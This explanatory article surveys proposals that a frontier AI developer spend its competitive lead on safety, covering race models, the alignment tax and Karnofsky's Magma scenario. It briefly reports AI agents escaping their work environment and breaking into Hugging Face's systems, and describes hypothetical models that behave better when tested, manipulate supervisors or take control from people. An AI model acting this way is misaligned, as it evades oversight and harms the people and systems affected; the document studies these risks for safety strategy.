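# Proposals that a leading AI developer should spend its lead on safety

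## What it means for a leading AI developer to spend its lead

Several companies and at least two countries are competing to build the most capable AI systems, and at any moment one of them is ahead. Since the mid-2010s, people who work on AI strategy have argued that whoever is ahead should use some or all of that advantage to slow down and make its systems safe before a less careful rival catches up. The proposals differ over when the leader should slow down, for how long, and whether the leader is a single company, a country or all the leading companies together.

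Suppose a company is six months ahead of its competitors. Its next model, half trained, does very well on tests of programming and research, but the safety team notices that it behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. Nobody on the team knows whether this is a quirk or a sign that the model would work against its operators if it had the chance. The company can finish the model and hope to repair the fault later, which keeps the six-month lead but carries the risk. It can slow down, for example by training in smaller steps and examining the model after each one. Or it can stop until the team understands what it has found, which might take two months or two years. If it stops, its lead shrinks, and if the lead runs out before the team has an answer, the company faces the same choice again, now against competitors who may never have looked for the fault.

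### What a lead is, and how long

A frontier developer is a company or project that trains the most capable AI systems. Its lead is the time its nearest rival would need to match its current capabilities. A developer spends its lead (some writers say "burns" it) when it accepts a smaller lead in order to put time or resources into safety. Much of this safety work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

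Many plans call for a developer to slow down once its AI reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold. Strategists closely watch for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks it has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that it was the main reason AI had advanced "drastically faster" since that summer, and that it could outrun developers' ability to understand and control their systems.

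Leads in AI tend to last months because rivals hire from the same pool of researchers, read many of the same papers and learn a lot just from seeing that something works. Older technologies give a rough idea of the range. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom looked at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The second country was about 49 months behind on the fission bomb, 36 on the fusion bomb, 4 on satellites, 1 on human spaceflight, 4 on intercontinental missiles and 60 on missiles that carry several warheads. Bostrom considered a lag of a few months to a few years typical.

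The length of a lead depends on how it is measured. The obvious method is to time how long a rival takes to release a model as good as the leader's, but this misses any much stronger model the leader may have kept internal. A lead can also be measured in computing power. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), pointed out that if all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computation and data. So a company whose ideas leak within weeks might still be well ahead if it owns several times the hardware.

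The same lead in months can mean very different gaps in ability, depending on how fast research is moving. Bostrom's book gives the example of a project that takes nine months to get from human-level AI to a system that contributes most of the effort of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A frontrunner with a six-month lead would finish three months before its rival reached the nine-month point. Its lead would still be six months, but the gap in ability could be wide enough for it to disable its competitors for good. Scott Alexander gives a more extreme version in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, where a country goes to bed six months behind and wakes up to find its rival has starships. He is sceptical that AI of the present kind will behave like that. If it did, the leader could still use its six months for a pause late in the process,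 but it would be far more tempted to keep going than it had been a year before.

### The argument in four steps

Nearly every version of the proposal rests on the same reasoning.

1. Competition makes developers hurry, and hurrying costs safety.
2. A developer with a lead can hurry less, because it can lose some time without losing its place.
3. Time is worth most to safety when AI is close to being dangerous, because researchers then have the systems they need to study.
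4. So the leader should give up some of its lead, around that point, in exchange for safety.

The claim that competition makes developers hurry rests on ordinary economics. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that a company will not spend more on safety once the money would earn a better return elsewhere, and in a race that rewards whoever is in front, speed often brings the better return. When one company cuts its precautions to go faster, the others' prospects worsen and they come under pressure to do the same. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models this as a game in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can skimp on safety to finish first. In the model, more teams and more enmity between them can raise the danger. There is also some evidence from outside the models. The newsletter Obsolete relayed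 a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. OpenAI's spokesperson responded by pointing to the company's updated safety framework.

The strength of this pressure is disputable. In remarks included in Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 28* (2015), the policy researcher Miles Brundage doubted that safety and capability trade off so neatly, because customers may reward careful companies and an AI that works with people may have to be safe to be useful. Grace added that a team that ignores safety may gain nothing of value by winning, so even selfish racers have a reason to take some care. Both points seem right, but neither weakens the argument much. The argument requires only that racers take fewer precautions than they would like, and Grace thought that many models of the race produce that result.

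A developer with a large enough lead can take precautions that might lose it first place in a close race. Bostrom's 2017 paper has the clearest early statement of this argument. Suppose that a method of control takes six extra months to design, build and test after the rest of the AI is finished. In a close race, a team that does this work may lose first place to one that skips it, and if enough teams are near the front, at least one probably will skip it. A team that is more than six months ahead can do the work and still be first. A lead can also let a developer use safeguards that make its system slower or weaker and still stay ahead. Other writers call this loss of performance the alignment tax.

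Bostrom's example also shows why timing matters. Some control work may depend on the details of the particular system, and if so, nobody can do it early. Amodei makes the same point from experience. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not deceive or act coherently in the world, and studying their alignment would have been like doing human psychology on bacteria. He thinks that by 2026 the models had become "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei had an interest in holding this view, since he spent 2023 building frontier models, but Bostrom, who had no product to sell, gave much the same reason in 2017.

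A simple model shows when a lead is long enough for a pause to restore safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms each choose a speed of development between zero (a pause) and one (a race), while a safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, which is less than one. Disaster becomes possible once the best system is above the threshold, and moving further above it never makes disaster less likely. Suppose the leader is a distance *G* ahead of its rival and *D* above the threshold, and it pauses while the rival races. The threshold rises by *gG* in the time *G* that the rival needs to catch up, so the leader gets back to safety first only if *D* is smaller than *gG*. If safety advances at half the top speed of capabilities, a six-month lead is enough only if the overshoot is less than three months of development at top speed.

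The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's "pacing" equilibrium behaves in roughly this way. It races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either safety or the rival catches up. The end of the lead need not start a new race, since two level firms both pause if they are not too far above the threshold. But the firms care only about their own profits, and when the risk of disaster is low, only racing, not pacing, is an equilibrium. Both are possible at intermediate risk, and only pacing is possible at high risk. The model also assumes that *g* is fixed, which limits what it can show about spending a lead, because a leader that moves its best people to safety work is trying to raise *g*.

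### Where the argument can fail

A leading developer may not have a lead to spend. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* (2015), saw no plausible way for one project to improve vastly faster than the rest of the world, because intelligence is a collection of many skills and "there's no one place to improve it". If he is right, leads will stay short. Even a real lead can be too short to make AI safe. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long".

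The leader has to know that it is ahead. If it overestimates its rivals, it will hurry needlessly, and if it underestimates them, it may pause and be overtaken. Formal models differ on whether better information helps. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's game, it increases the danger. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose their level of precaution once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching their rivals and can change speed at any time. Real developers constantly revise their plans, so the case for openness about internal models looks stronger than the case against it, at least where rivals would respond to restraint with restraint.

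A developer's willingness to spend its lead is harder to model. The developer in front might be the one that cares least, and pressure to slow down works best on companies that already worry. Alexander argued on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2022 that if OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all slowed down, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook that cared less about safety. He asked whether readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040 or from Facebook in 2044 (both dates were made up). Even a worried company has investors and customers to satisfy. For this reason, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

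Finally, spending a lead on safety is useful only if the extra time makes AI safer. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that it isn't, because alignment would normally take a great deal of trial and error, there is no room for error here, and today's engineers are nowhere near understanding their systems well enough. If so, a few extra months in careful hands would change little. Bostrom's later work on when to launch superintelligence, summarised in Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, reaches a more mixed result. A short wait is enough if safety research moves very fast, and waiting gains almost nothing if it barely moves. Long delays are worthwhile only when the pace is between those extremes, and the best delay usually comes out at months or a few years. The calculation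 weighs the risk of extinction against the years of life that superintelligence might add, so people who give more weight to future generations would probably wait longer.

### Four ways of slowing down

"Slowing down" can refer to quite different decisions, and they use up a lead at different rates.

*Pausing training* means the developer stops increasing the capabilities of its most capable model. This spends the lead fastest, since each month of pause uses up a month of lead if the rival keeps its pace. Pausing does nothing about systems that already exist. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a paused firm above the safety threshold still risks disaster every day until safety catches up.

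*Delaying release* means finishing the model but keeping it from customers. The company loses revenue, but its technical lead may keep growing, since its own researchers can use the model to build the next one. Outsiders can't tell a company that is holding back a model out of caution from one that is secretly racing ahead. A model can also do harm without being released to the public. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped the environment they were supposed to work in and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

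*Slowing research* means continuing to train models but improving them more slowly. This is now called pacing, which Amodei says "does not mean halting model training". In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), the AI safety advocate Daniel Eth compared a pause to braking a car, and pacing to declining to bolt on a rocket engine that nobody can switch off. A developer that paces itself loses its lead only as fast as its rivals outpace it, and loses none of it if they pace themselves too.

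*Moving staff or computing power to safety* need not involve a decision to slow down, although it will usually slow capability research. It is also the easiest of the four measures to promise. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to align superintelligence within four years, and pledged it 20% of the company's existing computing resources. Fortune (2024) reported that both heads of the team had left by the following May. Someone can favour this measure and oppose the others. Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that, until the Hugging Face attack, he would have opposed forcing a slowdown but supported shifting resources into alignment.

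A company can combine these. For example, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI responded to the attack by pausing some parts of its frontier development while continuing others.

### From the frontrunner of 2014 to the pacing debate

In *Superintelligence* Bostrom treated a lead mostly as a source of power. The frontrunner might get so far ahead that it could dictate the future, and the race to become the frontrunner might lead every team to sacrifice safety. His main remedy was collaboration. His 2017 paper focused instead on using a lead as slack. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes, expressed concern about a late "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". By 2022 some people inside the companies supported the idea of using a lead this way. Alexander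 quoted Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, as saying that the best course near superintelligence might be to pause and analyse the systems in minute detail. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, treated the lead as belonging to a country, and in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* he predicted that it would bring a decisive military advantage. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project called for the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown" instead of racing, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In September Amodei called for developers to pace the frontier by slowing down together, so that they have time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead.

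## How much safety a lead can pay for

How much safety a developer can achieve with its lead depends on how much extra time, money or computing power it needs to build an aligned system instead of an unaligned one, and on any performance it gives up by doing so. Strategists usually call this burden the alignment tax, or sometimes the safety tax. The earliest use of "alignment tax" listed in Wiktionary is from a talk that the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave in August 2019 at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent. He called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

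*Alignment Tax*, an AI Alignment Forum entry by the user markovial and others, describes two extremes. If the tax is zero, an aligned system works as well as any other, and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. If the tax is total, aligning a system makes it useless, and developers must choose between unaligned AI and no AI. The entry says the truth is probably somewhere in between. A lead makes the most difference in that middle range.

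### Cutting the tax or paying it

Christiano proposed two responses. Researchers can reduce the tax, either by advancing kinds of AI that are already easier to align or by finding ways to align the kinds companies are building anyway. Alternatively, companies and governments can become willing to pay it, which means holding a system back until it is aligned. Christiano later posted his slides as *AI alignment landscape* (2019). The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah noted in a comment there that improving the ability to pay is one of the two jobs Christiano's diagram gives to policy work. A lead also improves the ability to pay, but it doesn't reduce the tax.

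A safety method that takes less work and sacrifices less capability needs a smaller lead, and developers are more likely to use it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) makes this point about its own technique, which adds synthetic documents to a model's training data. It needs no new algorithms and seems to have only a marginal effect on general capabilities. A more demanding method slows developers down and gives them a reason to avoid it. In a 2022 paper that Wiktionary quotes, Ouyang and colleagues warned that an alignment tax "incentivizes the use of models that are unaligned but more capable".

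*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how training a model to refuse harmful requests affected its other abilities. The model had 32 billion parameters, and other researchers had already trained it to reason step by step. Before the safety training, it averaged 63.4% on three tests of mathematics and science and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful questions. Training on examples with long written reasoning cut harmful answers to 30.8% and accuracy to 56.3%. Training on short refusals cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but accuracy fell to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the original model had scored before it was trained to reason. The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so nearly all of the sacrifice was in performance.

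By late 2026, this loss of reasoning ability looked avoidable. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model on safety and reasoning together. At each step, they calculate which change to the model would improve safety and which would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning. This made models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters safer without reducing their general reasoning ability.

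Both experiments cover a small part of the problem, since a model that refuses to help with a crime may still pursue goals that its developers did not intend. They also measure only how long it takes to apply a known method. A frontier developer that spent its lead on safety would mostly be using the time to find a method, and an experiment on eight chips can't show in advance how long that would take.

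A leader that is able to slow down may still not want to. Fudenberg and Koh give an example of a firm with a small lead that is exactly at the safety threshold, facing a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the pace of safety research until the rival catches up, and then races, it earns only about 1.5% less than if it races from the start. A leader that cares only about profit therefore races. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, the same leader would choose to slow down.

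### One-off delays and running costs

Some safety work only has to be done once. A developer may need two months to find out why a model behaves differently when tested, and can then reuse the answer on later models. Other work recurs throughout development, such as having people approve each major step or examining every new version before training continues. *Safety tax functions* compares problems that need one-time work to buildings burning down, a problem that fire-resistant materials largely solve even for much bigger buildings. It compares problems that need recurring work to computer security, where each advance in the underlying systems opens new routes of attack. Most safety problems probably involve some of each, with a large effort at first and a smaller, permanent one afterwards.

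A simple budget shows what these costs do to a lead. Let *L* be the lead in months, *D* the one-off delay, and *G* the number of months that the next stretch of development would take without any safety costs. Let *t* be the running tax, as a fraction of that development time. The leader finishes the stretch after *D* + (1 + *t*)*G* months. A rival that starts *L* months behind and pays no tax finishes after *L* + *G* months. The difference is the lead that remains:

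lead left = *L* − *D* − *tG*

Suppose the leader is six months ahead, needs two months to fix a fault and is slowed by a running tax of 25% over a stretch that would otherwise take a year. The tax adds three months, so 6 − 2 − 3 leaves one month of lead. At a tax of one third nothing would be left, and at 50% the rival would finish two months ahead. At 25%, the lead would also run out if the stretch would take 16 months untaxed, rather than 12. A developer that slows down early can therefore lose its whole lead to a tax it could easily bear for a few months near the end.

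A company can also count lost performance against its lead by converting it into time. If a safeguard makes every model about as good as the company's models from two months earlier, the company loses two months of lead once, however long it keeps using the safeguard. But if the company uses its models to do its research, the loss keeps growing, because weaker models slow down the work on their successors.

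Two years before Christiano's talk, Yudkowsky proposed in *Aligning adds time* that a careful project would normally take longer than one that cuts every corner, even if both have the same ideas and computing power. He put the difference at a minimum of 50% or two years, whichever is less. The careful project would therefore need a lead of at least six months if the reckless one takes a year, and at least a year if it takes two. By "careful" he meant only that the project has a better than 25% chance of success.

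Yudkowsky's evidence was mainly analogy. He wrote that most of the cost of a rocket goes into stopping it from exploding, and that NASA has produced almost error-free software at a hundred times the usual cost per line. These examples come from fields where one failure can ruin everything, so they will convince people who already think AI is like that. His more general point is harder to dismiss. Software projects usually take longer than planned, and adding a strict reliability requirement rarely shortens them. This is a reason to expect some delay, but it gives little support for the 50% figure.

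The tax probably won't stay the same throughout, either. *Safety tax functions* suggests that it typically rises to a peak as a technology becomes dangerous and later settles at a lower level. Suppose the tax is 10% for six months, 60% for the next three and 10% for the last three. The leader gives up 2.7 months in total, less than the three months in the earlier example. But a company that will never accept a tax above 30% would refuse it during the three months when the technology needs the most care, even though its lead was long enough to cover the full 2.7 months.

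The budget also assumes that the rival keeps a constant speed and copies nothing from the leader. Copying can shorten a lead even if the leader spends none of it on safety. The constant speed is also doubtful, since a rival may react to the leader. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose fast, unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. So a big lead might push a rival into taking risks, while visible restraint might encourage it to be careful too. People playing a game have much less to lose than companies do, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Fudenberg and Koh give the follower a more calculated reason to race. If it slows down, the leader has to wait longer for it to catch up and is less willing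 to pause at all.

### A race in which safety costs speed

The best-known formal model of the problem, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), treats the rival's behaviour as a choice. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets capability as how quickly a firm could develop the technology without precautions, so a gap in capability between two teams is something like a lead in time.

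Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what the paper calls enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ (delta). The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team to overtake it. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to it, because that is the chance that its AI works. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the second team values that success at 1 − *e*, so staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

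*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

So the leader chooses safety of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1. With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and enmity (*e*) of 1, its safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 instead would have the same effect.

Converting the model to months makes it easier to compare with the budget. Suppose complete safety takes 12 months and the leader is six months ahead, so that Δ is 0.5. At *e* = 1 the leader can reach safety of 0.5, which takes six months, exactly its lead. The budget gives the same result when the rival takes no precautions. At *e* = 0.5 the leader can reach complete safety, which takes twice its lead, because the second team is also spending at least six months on safety and would gain nothing by skipping them. The budget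 is therefore too pessimistic if the rival cares about avoiding disaster and doesn't hate losing. The conversion assumes that each month adds the same amount of safety, which is unlikely in practice.

More competitors make this harder because they tend to shrink the leader's advantage. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum µ, the average gap between the top two of *n* teams is µ/(*n* + 1). With µ and *e* both equal to 1, the risk of disaster when every team knows every team's capability is about 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

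The paper is also known for its finding about information. Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows all of them. A higher µ means that skill matters more and skimping on safety gains less. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| µ | Enmity *e* | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
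|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but sharing information has mixed effects. When teams know only their own capabilities, weak teams take big risks, so a reckless winner is likely only if all the teams are weak. When all teams know one another's capabilities, the winner takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. Openness can therefore be safer than secrecy when both µ and enmity are low, as in the second row.

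Complete ignorance isn't a realistic option for today's developers, who constantly test their own models and their competitors'. The finding also depends on two strong assumptions, which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager relaxed in *Information in risky technology races*. In the original model, the most capable team is certain to win at any given level of safety, and only the winner's precautions matter. When they added luck, a team had less to gain from cutting corners for a small advantage. If luck played a large enough role, the race was perfectly safe whatever the teams knew, and publishing capabilities became the most dangerous option only when small advantages almost decided the race. Their second change, which let the losers' precautions affect the overall risk too, had two opposing effects. Weaker teams took more care, because their choices now mattered even if they lost. But each team also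 got less of the benefit of its own care, which tempted it to cut back. The second effect was stronger, so the expected risk of disaster rose.

AI companies have often overtaken one another, so luck seems to play some part in who leads. This strengthens the case for openness, but it also makes a lead less reliable. A developer that spends five months of a six-month lead on safety may fall behind if its rival has a good idea in the meantime. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

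### When the cost is negative or unknown

Some safety work requires no overall sacrifice because it also makes the product better. The word "tax" hides this, and so can the way researchers measure it. Sun and colleagues count only losses in reasoning, so they would record a tax of zero for a method that improved reasoning. Such improvements may be possible. Wiktionary quotes a 2021 paper in which Askell and colleagues reported no significant alignment tax for larger models, and a 2023 paper in which Kornai and colleagues expected a "safety dividend" because more rational systems would be both safer and more capable.

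Safety work that also improves the product lengthens the lead. A company has good reason to do it even in a close race, because customers don't want a coding assistant that ignores instructions or deletes their files. The company needs a lead for the work that customers won't notice, such as testing whether a well-behaved model would still behave well if it were sure that nobody was watching.

For some alignment problems, nobody knows how long a solution would take. Suppose a fault is equally likely to take two months or five years to fix. The average is 31 months, but a company with a six-month lead can't usefully plan around that figure, because it has either plenty of time or far too little. After two months without success, the company will know that it has the harder problem, but only if it can recognise a solution. *Safety tax functions* notes that uncertainty about the tax may shrink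 as developers do the work, or may remain if they cannot tell whether they have dealt with the problem. In the second case, a company could spend its whole lead on the problem and still not know whether it had solved it.

A company may also choose not to pause for safety at all if the pause would have to be very long. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that is slightly above the safety threshold may pause, but one that is far above it keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and staying at risk for too long. Unless it finds another way to deal with its rivals, a leader that cares only about profit may therefore spend some of its lead on a moderately hard safety problem but none on a very hard one.

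## Karnofsky's 2022 scenario of a company months ahead

In *AI strategy nearcasting*, Holden Karnofsky (2022), a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagined a developer that is close to building extremely powerful AI, is some months ahead of its competitors, and wants a good outcome for humanity rather than just profit. He then wrote a series of essays about what it should do.

### Planning as if it were soon

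Karnofsky wanted to fund work that would make AI go well, but many actions that help if AI develops in one way do harm if it develops in another. For example, helping a careful company get ahead looks sensible if what matters most is who builds powerful AI first, but much worse if the main danger is the competition itself. Such questions are hard to settle when powerful AI might be decades away.

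Karnofsky proposed "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions by assuming that the key events happen in a world much like today's. The main event in his nearcast is the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The name comes from "nowcasting", as when the website FiveThirtyEight estimated who would win an election if people voted that day. He thought such a scenario would be easier to picture in detail. If transformative AI does come soon, the assumptions will also be roughly right, and people will have had the least time to prepare. Strategists could also repeat the exercise as the world changes and see which conclusions still hold.

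He expected any nearcast to look silly in places with hindsight, and he pointed out a distortion in his own. It assumes that transformative AI is a year away while the world still looks ordinary, which implies an extremely sudden change, more sudden than he expected. The company in the scenario faces one big decision about one very powerful system. A real company deciding when to slow down may instead face twenty smaller decisions in a year, each about a system slightly more capable and more dangerous than the last, and none of them may look like the moment to stop.

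### Magma's choice

Karnofsky called the company Magma, a name he took from a scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within a year. They would train it, roughly, by giving it a thumbs up or a thumbs down on a very wide range of tasks, and they can't see much of what happens inside it. They can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months to make it safer, with little chance that someone else will deploy a comparable one in the meantime.

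Magma might have this time because it is ahead in money, algorithms or talent. But Karnofsky also allowed for the possibility that its closest competitors are about as cautious as it is. In that case Magma may have no lead in the usual sense, because its rivals could match it but choose not to. This kind of time is less secure, because a technical lead usually takes months to disappear, whereas a rival can stop being cautious almost immediately.

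Karnofsky called Magma's problem the deployment problem. Magma must decide when and how to deploy powerful AI without knowing how safe it is or how close anyone else is. It has to weigh two dangers. *Action risk* is the danger that Magma's system has goals nobody intended and takes control from people. *Inaction risk* is the danger that Magma holds back and a less careful developer deploys a dangerous system instead.

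Magma could use its spare months to lower the overall risk, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe if Magma deploys today and a 40% chance if a rival deploys instead. If these were the only options, Magma should deploy. But suppose another eleven months of work would halve the risk from Magma's system to 10%, with only a 10% chance that a rival deploys first. The overall risk from waiting is then 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40%, or 13%, which is lower than the 20% risk of deploying today.

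These numbers assume that Magma's system, once deployed, stops the rival's from doing harm. If Magma deployed today and the rival deployed anyway, the world would face both risks, for a combined risk of 52% if the two are independent. For this reason, Karnofsky wanted Magma to build AI that could reduce the danger from other developers' AI, and most of his plan explains how.

### Three phases

Karnofsky added a second imaginary organisation, IAIA (International AI Agency), which could be anything from a private nonprofit to an agency backed by a treaty. It tracks AI projects and acts against dangerous ones, although for most of the analysis he gave it little formal power. Governments tend to follow its advice because it has hired excellent people and argues its case well. He also assumed that Magma and IAIA are competent and well meaning and trust each other, which he admitted was rosy.

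*Phase 1* lasts until Magma has a system that is transformative and reliably aligned. Magma puts most of its effort into alignment. It tightens its security so that nobody can steal its models and its own unaligned systems can't escape. It also offers deals to its rivals, from sharing research to outright mergers. Rivals that owned shares in Magma, for example, would profit from its success and have less reason to race. Karnofsky thought these deals would get easier once it was clear who was likely to be first. Magma also publishes evidence of the danger, such as demonstrations of AI systems manipulating their supervisors.

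During this phase, IAIA tries to get other projects to behave like Magma. It monitors them, spreads safety methods and endorses careful projects, which may help them recruit staff or obtain computing power. It can press companies that cut corners to change, and recommend that governments penalise them or shut them down.

*Phase 2* begins when Magma is confident that some of its systems are very powerful and unlikely to cause a catastrophe. This doesn't require a general solution to alignment. Karnofsky expected a series of alignment problems as systems became more capable, so confidence in one model wouldn't automatically extend to the next. The main danger now comes from less careful developers, and Magma deploys its systems to protect against them. The systems find and patch security holes, look for signs of misaligned AI and improve the alignment methods that Magma gives to others. Karnofsky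 thought that even ordinary commercial products would help, because a misaligned AI trying to acquire money would have to compete with aligned ones. IAIA uses Magma's AI to check whether developers are keeping their agreements. IAIA might also require sufficiently capable models to do as well on alignment tests as they would if their developers had used the best methods available.

*Phase 3* begins when there is very little risk of anyone deploying misaligned AI. The world gets there if safe systems keep a large enough advantage over dangerous ones, if governments can enforce restrictions, or through a mixture of the two. People could still do terrible things with AI that obeys them, including seizing power.

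The move from Phase 2 to Phase 3 may never happen. Careless developers may outspend careful ones, or alignment methods may stop working on more advanced systems. Attack may also be so much easier than defence that a few dangerous systems could do catastrophic damage in a world full of safe ones. If the gentler measures looked likely to fail, Karnofsky wanted IAIA and Magma to ask governments to suppress dangerous projects by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and credible threats of military force. He could also imagine them arguing for deploying a system with a real chance of being misaligned, if rivals were about to deploy something worse. He set a high bar for this, because a company is inclined to think the world is better off if it goes first.

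### Waiting, then staying ahead

In Phase 1, Magma delays deployment and moves staff and computing power to safety, but it keeps working towards a system that is powerful as well as safe. In Phase 2 it tries to maintain its lead, which is roughly the opposite of spending it. It keeps improving its systems so that aligned AI stays ahead of everyone else's, and uses each generation to help align the next. The 6 to 24 months cover only Magma's first transformative systems, and the whole process could take much longer if it stays ahead.

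So Magma shouldn't spend its entire lead on alignment. Suppose it has a 12-month lead, and its systems would need 4 months to improve the world's defences enough to matter. Then it has 8 months to make them safe. If it takes all 12, it will have no time to use its aligned system before a careless rival deploys an unaligned one. Magma needs a longer lead than the careful team in Bostrom's example, which only had to finish first, because Magma must still reduce inaction risk after it finishes.

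Magma also has to be careful about what it shares with other developers. Explaining how to avoid a common alignment failure makes everyone safer, but explaining how to train a more capable model gives away part of Magma's lead. Karnofsky expected the two kinds of information to overlap considerably, since evidence that a system is dangerous is often evidence that it is powerful. He suggested sharing such information privately with cautious companies, and wanted developers to prepare the legal arrangements early. He left open how Magma would decide which companies were cautious enough. This seems to be the hardest part, because competitors have a strong incentive to appear cautious if doing so gives them access to Magma's research.

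### How often Magma would succeed

Eli Lifland and a co-author named Charlotte wrote a detailed response to the scenario, in which they each estimated the chance that Magma would avoid an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Lifland said 25%, and thought a few months of full-time work on the question would probably put his estimate between 10% and 50%. Charlotte said 56%, with a range of 42% to 78%. Lifland guessed that Karnofsky's estimate was roughly 50%.

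Lifland reached his figure by adding up the probabilities of the ways Magma might succeed in aligning an AI so well that people could hand it control of the future. He gave 10% to unforeseen theoretical insights and 5% each to a theory of how rational agents work, a messy practical method that turns out to be good enough, and using AI to find and redirect the goals inside a model. He thought all of the most promising routes would need a lot of help from AI.

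Charlotte gave a 10% to 60% chance that AI would do what its developers intend without months of extra work. If it didn't, she thought there was a 50% chance that Magma would have useful AI assistants. She estimated that Magma would avoid disaster 50% to 90% of the time with them and 10% of the time without them. The midpoints of her ranges give 0.35 + 0.65 × (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 61%, a little above the 56% from her own model. More than half of that 61% comes from cases where alignment is easy, in which the spare months don't affect whether Magma's own system is safe.

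Lifland and Charlotte also estimated how much the chance of success would fall if half of the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent, disappeared. Lifland estimated a relative drop of 3%, from 25% to about 24.3%, and Charlotte estimated one of 0.4%, from 56% to about 55.8%. Lifland said most of the variation comes from how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody controls. Both said these were rough guesses. Still, someone who accepts them should expect even a well-used lead to help in only a minority of cases.

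Their most interesting suggestion was that the leading companies agree to deploy whichever AI is most aligned, whoever built it. Safety research involves a lot of luck, so the company that puts the most resources into it won't always end up with the safest system. In their toy model, one firm puts a third more resources into alignment than another and then tests its own system. There is about a 30% chance that the results will make it prefer the other firm's AI. In that case, the best use of Magma's lead may be to let another company deploy first. They thought that helping other cautious companies and negotiating such an agreement might take from 1 to 36 months even if things went unusually well, so it could easily take longer than Magma has.

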